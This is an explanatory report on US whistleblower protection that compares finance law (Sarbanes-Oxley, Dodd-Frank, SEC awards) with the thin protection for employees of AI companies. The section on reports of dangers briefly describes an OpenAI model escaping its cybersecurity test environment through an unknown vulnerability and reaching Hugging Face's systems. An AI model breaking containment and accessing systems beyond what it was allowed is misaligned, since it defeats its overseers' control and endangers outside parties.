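# Whistleblower protection in US finance and in AI companies

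## What does whistleblower law do, and why compare finance with AI?

Whistleblower law consists of the statutes and rules that protect people who report wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation. A whistleblower here means a current or former worker who makes such a report to someone able to act on it, such as a manager, a regulator or a member of Congress. Most whistleblowers see themselves simply as committed employees doing their jobs, according to *Whistleblowing 101*, a guide from the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises the US House of Representatives on whistleblowing.

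The legal protection an American whistleblower gets depends heavily on the industry. Congress wrote strong laws for finance after the energy company Enron collapsed and again after the 2008 financial crisis. It has written none for the people who build advanced AI, although a few states have begun to.

### At-will employment

In every state except Montana, the law presumes that employment is "at will", meaning that the employer can end it at any time, for any reason or none, and the employee can leave on the same terms. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) describes this as a default that a contract can change. Union agreements usually allow dismissal only for cause, but companies tend to negotiate individual contracts only with senior staff. At-will employers can also cut pay or benefits without notice. Montana's 1987 statute requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary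 period and limits damages to four years of lost wages.

An at-will employer still may not dismiss someone for an illegal reason. Firing someone over a report is illegal only if a statute, or a line of decisions in the state's courts, covers that kind of report. The federal government's *Termination guidance for employers* makes the protection sound more general than it is by listing retaliation for reporting illegal or unsafe workplace practices among the illegal reasons.

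Many courts allow an employee to sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, and firing someone for reporting the employer's crime is a standard example. But most states, as NCSL explains, recognize only public policy found in their constitutions and statutes, and some courts reject the claim where a statute already provides a remedy. A bookkeeper fired for reporting fraudulent accounts has a reasonable case under this doctrine, but an engineer fired for warning about a hazard that no statute mentions probably has no case unless a legislature has protected such warnings.

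### Protection, payment and limits on contracts

Whistleblower laws use three tools. The most common is protection from retaliation, meaning protection from dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm done to a worker because of a report. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates many retaliation complaints. To find unlawful retaliation, its investigators must establish that the employee did something the statute protects, that the employer knew or suspected it, that the employer then acted against the employee, and that the report caused that action.

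Causation is hard to prove because an employer can nearly always point to some other reason for its decision. Many statutes therefore require less proof from the worker. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most civil servants in the federal executive branch, a worker only has to show that the report was a "contributing factor", meaning it played some part in the decision. Under the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards*, the employer must then meet a heavier burden and prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A worker who wins usually gets some mix of reinstatement, back pay and legal fees.

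A remedy for retaliation at best puts the worker back where he or she would have been, and it often falls short because a reputation as a troublemaker can follow someone from one employer to the next. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, must also pay an award to an eligible person who voluntarily supplies original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. A person can qualify without having suffered retaliation. The award is between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports awards of more than $60 million to 48 people that year.

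The remaining tool limits what contracts can do. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a person to reveal a company's confidential information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if it relies only on public facts. A ban on retaliation may do little against either. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, from the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, points out that such bans mostly concern the job itself and leave private-sector workers open to lawsuits from their employers. Someone who has resigned has no job to lose but can still be sued for breach of contract.

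Under the SEC's Rule 21F-17, nobody may impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that the SEC has brought many enforcement actions over agreements or other conduct that could impede a report, even when no report was actually impeded.

### Who reports, about what, to whom, and with what belief

Each statute protects only some reports, called "protected disclosures". Whether a report qualifies depends on who made it, what it was about, who received it, and what the reporter believed. These requirements vary considerably, even between two versions of the same law. The table compares the federal statute for employees of government contractors with the current and earlier versions of New York's general statute for private employees. The federal wording comes from the U.S. Code, the current New York wording from the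 New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*, and the earlier wording from *Old Labor Law Section 740*, a copy of the text from the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King.

| Law | Who | About what | To whom | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal contractor statute | Employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees | Gross mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority or a breach of law connected with federal contracts, grants or funds; or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general (agencies' own watchdogs), the Government Accountability Office, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, or company staff who handle misconduct | Reasonable belief |
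| New York, since January 2022 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A breach of any law, rule or regulation; or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reasonable belief |
| New York, earlier text | Employees | A breach of law that also creates such a danger; or health care fraud | A supervisor or a public body | The breach had to be real |

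The limits in the "who" column can exclude people with good information. The House ombuds office would extend protection to job applicants, volunteers and anyone else in a position to expose wrongdoing, but few statutes go that far. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, gives its specific protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies.

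The "to whom" column does not include journalists, so a worker whose claims are all true can still lose protection by going to a newspaper first. New York also requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer, and to allow a reasonable time to fix the problem, before they go to a public body. The statute waives this requirement if the danger is imminent and serious, if a minor's welfare is at risk, or if the employee reasonably believes that evidence will be destroyed, that someone will be physically harmed, or that a supervisor already knows about the problem and will not act.

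Modern whistleblower laws usually apply a "reasonable belief" test, which protects a reporter who turns out to be wrong if a person with the same knowledge could have believed the same thing. OSHA generally applies this test to the laws it enforces. New York's law lacked it under its older wording, and in *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group, Inc* (2003) the New York Appellate Division upheld the dismissal of a worker's suit because the worker had not established that the employer's practices were an actual violation that endangered the public. Few employees can meet that standard when they have to decide whether to speak, since the employer usually has the documents that would settle the matter.

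### Reports of a violation and reports of a danger

For AI, the most important question is what a worker's report must be about to be protected. Most private-sector statutes protect workers who report violations of specified laws. A smaller group also protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. These include the Whistleblower Protection Act and the contractor statute. New York's law joined them in 2022, when it began to require employees to show either a violation or a danger, rather than both.

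One advantage of the violation-based approach is that employer and employee can both look up the rule, and a court can compare the conduct with its text. Whether something is a danger is a matter of judgement, and employers may reasonably worry about a law that protects every misgiving. The words "substantial and specific" are meant to address that worry, and they need not make the standard impossible to meet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) observes that federal law has used the phrase for decades and that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe.

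The violation-based approach works badly when technology moves ahead of the law. Sayidali and colleagues give an example from 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, there might have been only a risk to report, not yet a breach of law. In their view, it is unclear whether current law would protect that employee, because private-sector protections generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing and most states other than New York protect only reports of legal violations.

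Their article is an opinion piece in favour of new legislation, and existing protection is slightly better than they suggest on one point. The contractor statute covers private employees, and its wording does not require the danger to come from the federal contract. An employee of an AI company that does government work might be able to use it, though not for a disclosure related to the activities of an intelligence agency the company serves. We can only guess how far a court would apply that wording to an AI model.

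### A separate statute for each industry

The United States has no single whistleblower law for the private sector. Congress began by protecting federal employees in 1978, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*, and protections have grown a great deal since. That overview covers 18 statutes for particular private industries. The Congressional Research Service's broader *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Anti-Retaliation Laws* (2013) reviewed forty. OSHA alone enforces more than 20, in fields including airlines, trucking, food, pipelines, railways, tax and antitrust. For instance, the Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear workers who report violations of the Atomic Energy Act, according to OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2019).

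These laws are similar but differ in details that can decide a case. The deadline for filing a complaint ranges from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act. The laws also differ in whether a worker must meet the contributing-factor test or a stricter one, and in whether the worker can get a jury trial or only an administrative hearing. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds finds these disparities most apparent between older and newer laws, so a worker's rights depend partly on when Congress last updated the law covering their industry.

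The same office states that technology workers have no whistleblower statute of their own, but suggests that they may be able to use laws on other subjects, such as workplace safety or securities fraud. Their protection therefore depends on whether an existing law happens to cover what they report. If an engineer at an AI company reports that executives lied to investors about a product, securities law may well apply. If a colleague reports that the product could help someone attack a power grid, there may be no federal statute to invoke, even though the public would more urgently want to hear that report.

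### Why finance is the comparison

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff test models before release, see them fail, and know which safeguards the company dropped or postponed. Outsiders see the finished product and whatever the company chooses or is required to publish.

Investors are in a similar position when they cannot inspect a company's accounts, and finance law has used all three tools to protect them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protect employees from retaliation, Dodd-Frank also created the SEC's awards, and Rule 21F-17 restricts contracts that impede reporting to the SEC. No federal statute provides any of the three specifically for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would add protection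 from retaliation but no awards. It was still pending when Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) appeared in November. Some states already have protections, including California's SB 53 and New York's general statute. Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Connecticut has also adopted whistleblower protections as part of a narrow AI law.

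Each major whistleblower law in finance followed a disaster that insiders had not stopped, and Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to act on AI before the same thing happens there. Their reading of the history is fair, but finance is an imperfect model for AI. Its protections apply to reports of violations, which a large body of securities law defines, and its awards depend on a regulator that collects large penalties. AI has much less law defining violations and much less penalty money. A statute that simply replaced "securities" with "AI" would therefore give employees few violations to report and an agency little money for awards.

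## How does finance law protect an employee from retaliation?

Two federal provisions provide most of the protection. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report fraud or breaches of securities rules, even if they tell only their own manager. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money and more time to sue, but only to people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who reports a problem only inside the company must rely on Sarbanes-Oxley.

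### Enron and the origin of section 806

Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts. Congress found that a "corporate code of silence" had discouraged its employees from reporting the fraud to the authorities or even to their own superiors. Those who tried faced retaliation, as Justice Ginsburg recounted in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), a Supreme Court opinion on section 806. Enron's accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, took a partner off the Enron team after Enron officials objected to the partner's questions about its accounting. Within hours of a complaint from Enron, the brokerage UBS PaineWebber fired a broker who had advised some Enron employees to sell their shares.

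Enron's outside lawyers told company officials that the law at the time generally did not forbid efforts to quiet whistleblowers. Congress saw this as a serious gap, because employees are often the only firsthand witnesses to a complex fraud. To fill it, Congress passed what is now the main whistleblower law in finance, borrowing the wording and procedures of a 2000 statute that protects airline workers who report safety violations.

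### Which employers and reports section 806 covers

The statute, which OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* reproduces, applies to companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file regular reports with it. These are mostly companies listed on a stock exchange. In 2010 Congress added credit rating agencies and subsidiaries whose results these companies include in their consolidated accounts. The ban on retaliation also binds the officers, employees, contractors, subcontractors and agents of all these companies.

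Section 806 protects an employee only for reporting conduct that the employee reasonably believes is mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, securities fraud, or a violation of an SEC rule or a federal law on fraud against shareholders. The list has no general category for dangerous conduct, so an analyst who warns that a bank is taking reckless but lawful risks has no claim unless the analyst also reasonably believes that the bank has misled investors about those risks or broken another rule on the list.

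The report can go to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, to a member or committee of Congress, to a supervisor, or to someone at the company with authority to investigate misconduct. The section also protects employees who testify or otherwise help in a proceeding about one of the listed violations.

The reference to contractors was at issue in *Lawson v. FMR*. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang had worked for privately held companies that manage the Fidelity mutual funds. Lawson had complained that the accounts overstated the cost of running some funds, which could have raised investors' fees. Zang had raised concerns about errors in a draft SEC filing. Zang said his employer fired him for this, and Lawson said a series of hostile acts had in effect forced her out. Their employers replied that section 806 protects only the staff of public companies.

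Mutual funds are public companies under the statute, but almost none have employees. The employers' reading would have protected nobody in the industry who could discover a fraud on fund investors. The Supreme Court rejected that reading and held that a contractor may not retaliate against its own staff. The vote was 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lawson v. FMR LLC*.

The dissenters objected that the majority's reading would also protect babysitters and gardeners who work for a public company's employees. Ginsburg accepted that the statute's wording covers them but thought such cases unlikely. The Labor Department had treated contractors' employees as protected for almost a decade, and the employers' side could not identify one claim by a contractor's employee that was unrelated to shareholder fraud.

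The Court did not decide how closely a private employer must be linked to a public company for section 806 to apply. The government suggested protecting a contractor's employee only when the report concerns the contractor's work for the public company. An appeals court had earlier doubted that a private business comes under the section merely by buying a box of rubber bands from Walmart. Employees of private companies can use section 806 in some cases, but it is unclear which.

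### From complaint to judgment

An employee who wants to use section 806 must first complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation or of becoming aware of it. OSHA, which is part of the department, investigates and issues a decision. The losing side can appeal to an administrative law judge, then to the department's Administrative Review Board, and finally to a federal appeals court.

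The employee can also take the case to a federal district court if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith. The court considers the case afresh, and either side can ask for a jury. Lawson and Zang both took this route. Few disputed cases are likely to get through all the department's stages in six months, so an employee who wants a jury can usually get one by waiting.

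An employee who wins can recover whatever is necessary to "make the employee whole", including reinstatement with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and special damages for other losses the retaliation caused. The employer must also pay the employee's reasonable legal fees. The section does not provide for punitive damages, so in principle the employer pays only for the harm it did.

Many employment contracts require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator rather than a court hears any dispute. Section 806 makes such a clause unenforceable for retaliation claims under the section if the employee signed it before the dispute arose. An employer also cannot use an agreement, a policy or a condition of employment to make staff waive their rights under the section. The employee's other claims, such as one over an unpaid bonus, may still have to go to arbitration.

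### The contributing-factor test in *Murray v. UBS*

Most disputes under section 806 are about why the employer acted. The section uses the same contributing-factor test as the Whistleblower Protection Act, so once the employee shows that the report played some part in the employer's decision, the burden of proof shifts to the employer. The Supreme Court considered the meaning of this test in the case of Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the Swiss bank UBS.

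Murray wrote reports for UBS clients on bonds backed by commercial mortgages. SEC rules required him to certify that the reports were independent and gave his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to make the reports more favourable to their business. According to Justia's summary of the Supreme Court's decision, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the supervisor told Murray to write what the business wanted, and later recommended removing him from the job despite having recently given him a strong review. UBS fired him about a month after his second complaint. The bank has maintained that it was cutting thousands of jobs to save money and that Murray's complaints played no part in his firing.

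A jury awarded Murray $903,300 in December 2017. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, overturned the verdict in 2022 because the trial judge had not required proof of "retaliatory intent". In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling, holding that an employee does not have to prove that the employer felt hostility. A manager who fires a whistleblower without ill will, to keep the peace with a trading desk, has still treated the employee worse because of the report. The Court also thought that requiring proof of hostility would defeat the purpose of shifting the burden to the employer, who knows most about its own reasons.

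UBS and its supporters argued that employers would now be liable for ordinary personnel decisions. The Court answered that an employer is not liable if it proves that it would have dismissed an otherwise identical employee who had made no report. The Court acknowledged that the test protects employers less than some others in discrimination law do, and said that Congress had designed it that way.

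When Murray's case went back to the appeals court, UBS attacked another part of the judge's instructions, which had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit threw out the verdict again, with one judge dissenting. The majority wrote that a report must help cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that has other reasons for firing someone but first asks a lawyer whether the person's earlier report creates a risk of a lawsuit. The report then affects how the dismissal comes about without contributing to it.

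The distinction is sound in principle, but probably matters in few real cases. Murray's lawyers could cite decisions from ten other federal appeals courts that used much the same words as the trial judge. The Second Circuit noted, however, that none had considered whether those words were suitable for a jury. For now, employees in New York, where much of the US finance industry works, face a slightly stricter version of the test.

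In November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Murray's second appeal, as Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025) reported. A judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026, and the parties settled the next month, 14 years after UBS fired him. The case also shows why recovering legal fees matters. According to the timeline in Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*, the trial court had awarded $1.77 million in fees and costs, which was nearly twice the verdict but only about half of what Murray's lawyers had requested. Murray lost the fee award when the verdict was overturned.

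### Dodd-Frank and the report to the SEC

Dodd-Frank improves on several parts of this system. Its text, in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, forbids retaliation by any employer, public or private. Employees can sue in federal court without first going to the Labor Department, and those who win receive twice their lost pay, with interest.

The time limits are also far longer. An employee cannot sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after they knew or should have known the important facts, and ten years is the absolute maximum. The Supreme Court has called six years the default, but someone who learns of a dismissal on the day it happens would still be wise to sue within three.

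The statute protects only a "whistleblower", which it defines as someone who gives the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws. The SEC's rules were at first more generous, requiring a report to the SEC for an award but not for protection from retaliation.

The U.S. Supreme Court ended that in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers had told senior managers at Digital Realty about suspected securities violations, and said that the company fired him shortly afterwards. All nine justices agreed that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because he had not told the SEC. The Court reasoned that Congress had clearly defined "whistleblower" and had mainly wanted people to bring information to the SEC.

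The government objected that a company's liability for the same misconduct would now depend on whether the employee had also reported to the SEC. The Court did not find it strange to reserve the stronger remedies for people who had reported to the SEC, as Congress wanted. It added that an employee who reports to both the SEC and a manager is protected even if the employer retaliates only over the report to the manager.

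The ruling follows Dodd-Frank's text closely, but it gives employees a reason to contact the SEC before their company has had a chance to fix the problem. Auditors and lawyers whose duties require them to report internally first have no protection under Dodd-Frank until they also go to the SEC. A 2021 bill, reproduced in Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Protection Reform Act of 2021* (2021), would have extended the protection to employees who had not reported to the SEC, but Congress did not pass it.

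Dodd-Frank is also weaker than Sarbanes-Oxley in some ways. Its text does not include the contributing-factor test or list special damages. It has no ban on forced arbitration, so an employer can try to move a Dodd-Frank claim out of court if the employee's contract has an arbitration clause.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Companies that report to the SEC, their consolidated subsidiaries, rating agencies, and contractors of any of these | Any employer |
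| Subject of the report | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud; a breach of an SEC rule; a breach of federal law on shareholder fraud | A violation of the securities laws |
| Recipient | A supervisor or internal investigator, a federal agency, or Congress | The SEC; after that, also other recipients that securities law recognizes |
| First step | Complaint to the Labor Department | Lawsuit in federal court |
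| Deadline | 180 days | Six years by default, subject to the three-year and ten-year limits |
| Causation | The report was a contributing factor | The employer acted "because of" the report |
| Back pay | Actual loss, with interest | Double the loss, with interest |
| Special damages | Yes | Not listed |
| Jury | Yes, in federal court | Not mentioned |
| Forced arbitration | Banned | No ban |

### An example with dates and sums

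Suppose a risk analyst at a listed bank earns $150,000 a year. On March 2, 2026, she tells her manager that the bank's latest quarterly report hides losses on property loans. The bank dismisses her on April 1 and says it is cutting 40 jobs.

If she has told only her manager, she must rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. Her complaint must reach the Labor Department by September 28, which is 180 days after the dismissal. If she files on June 1 and the department has not issued a final decision by November 28, she can take the case to federal court.

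The outcome may depend on how the bank chose the 40 people. If her manager added her name to the list after March 2 because of what she had said, her whistleblowing contributed to the dismissal. The bank would then need clear and convincing evidence that she would have lost her job anyway, such as a February ranking that placed her near the bottom. She does not have to prove that the manager disliked her. She also does not have to prove that the quarterly report was false, as long as she reasonably believed it was.

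If she is out of work for a year, then takes a job that pays $90,000, and a court rules in her favour on April 1, 2028, she will have lost $150,000 in the first year and $60,000 in the second, or $210,000 in total. If she can also prove $50,000 in special damages, Sarbanes-Oxley entitles her to $260,000, plus interest and legal fees. The 2028 date is optimistic, because Murray waited more than five years for a verdict.

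If she had also sent the information to the SEC on March 16, through its website or on its official form, she could sue under Dodd-Frank from the day of her dismissal. She would have until April 1, 2029, even on the cautious reading of the deadline. Double back pay would come to $420,000, again with interest and legal fees. This remedy leaves out special damages, so it is worth more than the Sarbanes-Oxley remedy only when the lost pay exceeds those damages. She can bring both claims because each statute preserves rights under other laws, but she is unlikely to collect the same lost wages twice.

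If the employee first contacts the SEC in May 2026, after she is dismissed, then like Somers she cannot use Dodd-Frank to challenge the dismissal. She might still qualify for an SEC award. But if she also misses the September deadline, she loses her Sarbanes-Oxley claim too.

### Bank employees and reports of money laundering

A separate provision, 12 U.S.C. 1831j, protects employees of banks with federal deposit insurance who report to a federal banking agency or the Attorney General. It covers reports of possible violations of any law or regulation, gross mismanagement, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Finance law therefore protects some reports that do not allege a violation. The provision does not cover reports made only within the bank, so the analyst in the example could not have used it after speaking only to her manager.

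31 U.S.C. 5323 protects employees who report money laundering internally or to the government. It excludes employees of insured banks, who have to use the banking provision instead. Dodd-Frank separately protects people who work in consumer finance, and the Supreme Court noted in *Digital Realty* that this protection does not require a report to a government agency.

### How often employees win

Few employees won retaliation cases in the first three years after Sarbanes-Oxley took effect. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions from that period. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the initial stage and 6.5% of appeals within the Labor Department. Moberly concluded that officials had read the law narrowly and had sometimes misapplied it to the employees' disadvantage.

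The problem extended beyond finance. In 2010 the Labor Department's Inspector General reviewed more than 1,200 OSHA investigations under all the whistleblower laws OSHA then enforced. Common Dreams (2010) reported that workers won 2% of the cases and settled another 21%.

More recent figures are no better. The table uses OSHA statistics to show how Sarbanes-Oxley complaints ended at the agency in fiscal years 2018 to 2023.

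| Outcome | 2023 | 2018–2023 | Share, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 2 | 9 | 1% |
| Settled | 17 | 156 | 19% |
| Dismissed | 73 | 466 | 58% |
| Moved to federal court | 12 | 89 | 11% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 83 | 10% |
| Total | 114 | 803 | |

An employee who files a complaint has about a one in five chance of a favourable result at OSHA, nearly always through a settlement. The figures do not show how many of the dismissed complaints deserved to succeed. Employers have good reason to settle the strongest cases. Some employees with strong cases move to federal court, and others win on appeal after OSHA dismisses their complaints. The true success rate is therefore higher than 1%, but it cannot be calculated from these figures.

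Sarbanes-Oxley sets an easier test of causation and a much longer deadline than the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which covers ordinary workplace safety complaints. The easier test has not produced visibly better results for employees at this stage. Over the same six years, 19% of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints ended in a settlement, against 27% under the workplace safety law, and findings for the employee were about equally rare. Securities cases are harder to investigate and often involve larger sums, which may explain some of the difference.

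A few employees win large sums. OSHA ordered Wells Fargo to pay $22 million to a senior manager the bank had dismissed, according to EHS Daily Advisor. But such orders can be appealed.

OSHA's whistleblower staff has also shrunk, from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while new complaints under all its statutes rose to 3,352, according to the law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. The Labor Department's budget proposal for 2027 would move 38 of those employees to a new Office of Civil Rights, which would take over Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and those under every other whistleblower law except the Occupational Safety and Health Act. If this slows investigations, more employees will be able to take their cases to a jury, but only those who can find a lawyer and afford to wait will benefit.

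## How do the financial rewards for reporting work?

Whistleblower awards pay people for information, unlike retaliation claims, which compensate employees for harm. Dodd-Frank created the SEC's award programme in 2010, and the SEC had awarded more than $2 billion by June 2026, according to Silver Law Group (2026), a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Treasury and the IRS have similar programmes. Under the False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, a whistleblower can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

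### What qualifies for an SEC award

A whistleblower earns the SEC's 10% to 30% award only by volunteering original information that leads to a successful case. The SEC's explanation of its denials shows that each condition can exclude people whose information was accurate.

Information counts as voluntary only if the whistleblower offers it before the SEC or certain other authorities ask about the subject. An employee who hands over incriminating emails only in response to an SEC request receives no reward for them.

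Information is original if it comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis. The whistleblower does not have to be an employee. An investor can qualify by working out from public documents that a company's accounts make no sense, and so can a short-seller, who profits when the share price falls.

The SEC's enforcement staff must also use the information in the case, either to open a new investigation or to help with an existing one. A correct tip does not qualify if nobody working on the case saw it.

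Finally, the whistleblower has to tell the SEC itself, and promptly. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme but gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way. A federal appeals court upheld the SEC's decision to deny him an award.

### From tip to payment

The risk analyst in the earlier example, who told the SEC that her bank was hiding losses on property loans, could have stayed anonymous only by using a lawyer. Silver Law Group and its partner firm take such cases for a share of any award, so a client pays nothing upfront. She would probably wait years while the SEC investigated, and might help its staff understand documents and find witnesses.

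When a case ends with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC publishes a notice, and anyone who thinks they contributed can apply for an award. The whistleblower office issues a preliminary determination, and the SEC's commissioners then make the final decision. In fiscal year 2025, the office recommended awards in 82 preliminary determinations and denials in 114.

An unsuccessful applicant can go to a federal appeals court. In May 2026, the D.C. Circuit ordered the SEC to reconsider its denial of an award to an anonymous man whose information had led to a successful case. Corso (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Says SEC Whistleblower Denial Doesn't Pass Muster* that the court found the SEC had not adequately explained its decision.

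The SEC pays awards from the Investor Protection Fund, which Dodd-Frank set up. The fund's money comes entirely from sanctions that violators pay. The fund paid whistleblowers about $170 million in fiscal year 2025, far more than the $60 million in new awards that year, apparently because the SEC was still paying awards from earlier years. The fund ended the year with $319 million.

### How the SEC sets the percentage

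Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if that would be $5 million or less. The presumption does not apply if the whistleblower took part in the wrongdoing, waited unreasonably long to report it, or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. The SEC can also set the presumption aside if the whistleblower gave only limited help or a maximum award would be against the public interest.

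For larger awards, the SEC raises the percentage based on how important the information was, how much the whistleblower helped, and how valuable the case is to law enforcement. A case is more valuable if investors are still losing money. The SEC lowers the percentage if the whistleblower delayed reporting or was involved in the misconduct. In fiscal year 2025, it cut eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. It cannot lower the percentage just because the award would be large.

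Reporting inside the company can also raise the percentage. This partly offsets the incentive that *Digital Realty* gave employees to bypass their managers.

The table shows what the analyst could receive if she was the only whistleblower, reported promptly, helped the staff and had no part in the misconduct.

| Sanctions ordered | Money collected | Her award |
|---|---|---|
| $900,000 | $900,000 | Nothing, because the sanctions are below the threshold |
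| $12 million | $12 million | $3.6 million, under the 30% presumption |
| $40 million | $40 million | Between $4 million and $12 million |
| $40 million | $2 million | $600,000, if the SEC expects to collect no more |
| $40 million | Nothing | Nothing |

An award of $3.6 million is more than eight times the $420,000 in double back pay that she could win for retaliation, and she could receive both. If a colleague had also sent useful information, the two would have to share the award, because the 30% limit applies to the combined awards of all whistleblowers in a case.

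Awards are less predictable just above the presumption's limit than just below it. A sole whistleblower would normally receive $4.8 million from a case that brings in $16 million, but could receive anything from $2 million to $6 million from one that brings in $20 million.

Whistleblowers sometimes receive nothing. In September 2025 the SEC granted an award to someone who had explained complicated transactions to its staff and identified important witnesses and documents, but it paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money. By contrast, a client of Silver Law Group received $19.95 million in 2026, roughly a quarter of a settlement of more than $75 million, after reporting alleged market manipulation that the SEC had not known about.

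### Awards, tips and denials since 2023

The next table uses the SEC's fiscal years, which end on September 30. The 2023 award figures come from Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026), and the 2023 and 2024 tip counts come from Arnold & Porter's *Top Takeaways SEC Whistleblower Annual Report* (2024). The 2026 figures and the number of enforcement cases come from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). "New cases" are the SEC's "stand-alone actions", which exclude late-filing cases and proceedings that follow from an earlier conviction or court order.

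| Fiscal year | Total awards | People | Average award | Tips | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million | 18,354 | 501 |
| 2024 | Over $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million | 24,980 | 431 |
| 2025 | Over $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million | About 27,000 | 303 |
| 2026 | Over $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million | About 26,000 | 235 |

A few very large awards account for much of the variation in yearly totals. Two people shared $98 million in 2024, according to Holland & Knight (2024). Without that award, the total for 2024 would have been almost the same as for 2026.

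Two people also account for much of the growth in tips. They sent about 7,000 in 2023, 14,000 in 2024 and 12,000 of the 27,000 sent in 2025. Tips from everyone else rose by more than a third in 2025, to about 15,000, after staying at about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* had taken the flat figures for those two years as a sign that the programme was levelling off.

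Very few tips lead to an award. In 2026 the SEC made about one award for every 400 tips it received. This ratio is only a rough guide to a whistleblower's chances, because awards usually concern tips sent years earlier, and one person can send many tips.

Most people who apply for an award don't get one. The SEC denied awards to 275 people in fiscal year 2025 and barred five from the programme, which it can do to people who repeatedly file frivolous claims. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* calculates that about 16% of final decisions in 2025 granted an award, down from about 35% in 2024. The drop does not prove that the SEC had become harsher, because it was also using a faster procedure to work through claims, and clearing many weak claims in one year would lower that year's success rate.

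### The dispute over the fall in awards

The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower award claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026 (October to December 2025), according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Since 2016, it had made no awards in the first quarter of a fiscal year only once before.

Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center and whose law firm represents whistleblowers, called the SEC's small awards and "overly technical denials" self-defeating. Kohn thinks only large awards persuade senior executives to come forward. Wang reported the criticism in August 2026 along with the claim that the average award had reached a historic low, but by Wang's own figures the average for the year so far was more than $3 million, well above the 2025 average. The typical award was small, since 14 people had received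 less than $500,000 each while three had received nearly 90% of the money.

The complaint about small awards is weaker than the one about denials. Because of the 30% presumption, someone who receives $400,000 has probably received the maximum in a small case, and the SEC could not pay much more without winning larger cases. The SEC has much more discretion over whether a tip was original, voluntary and useful, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling in May suggests that it did not always explain those decisions well.

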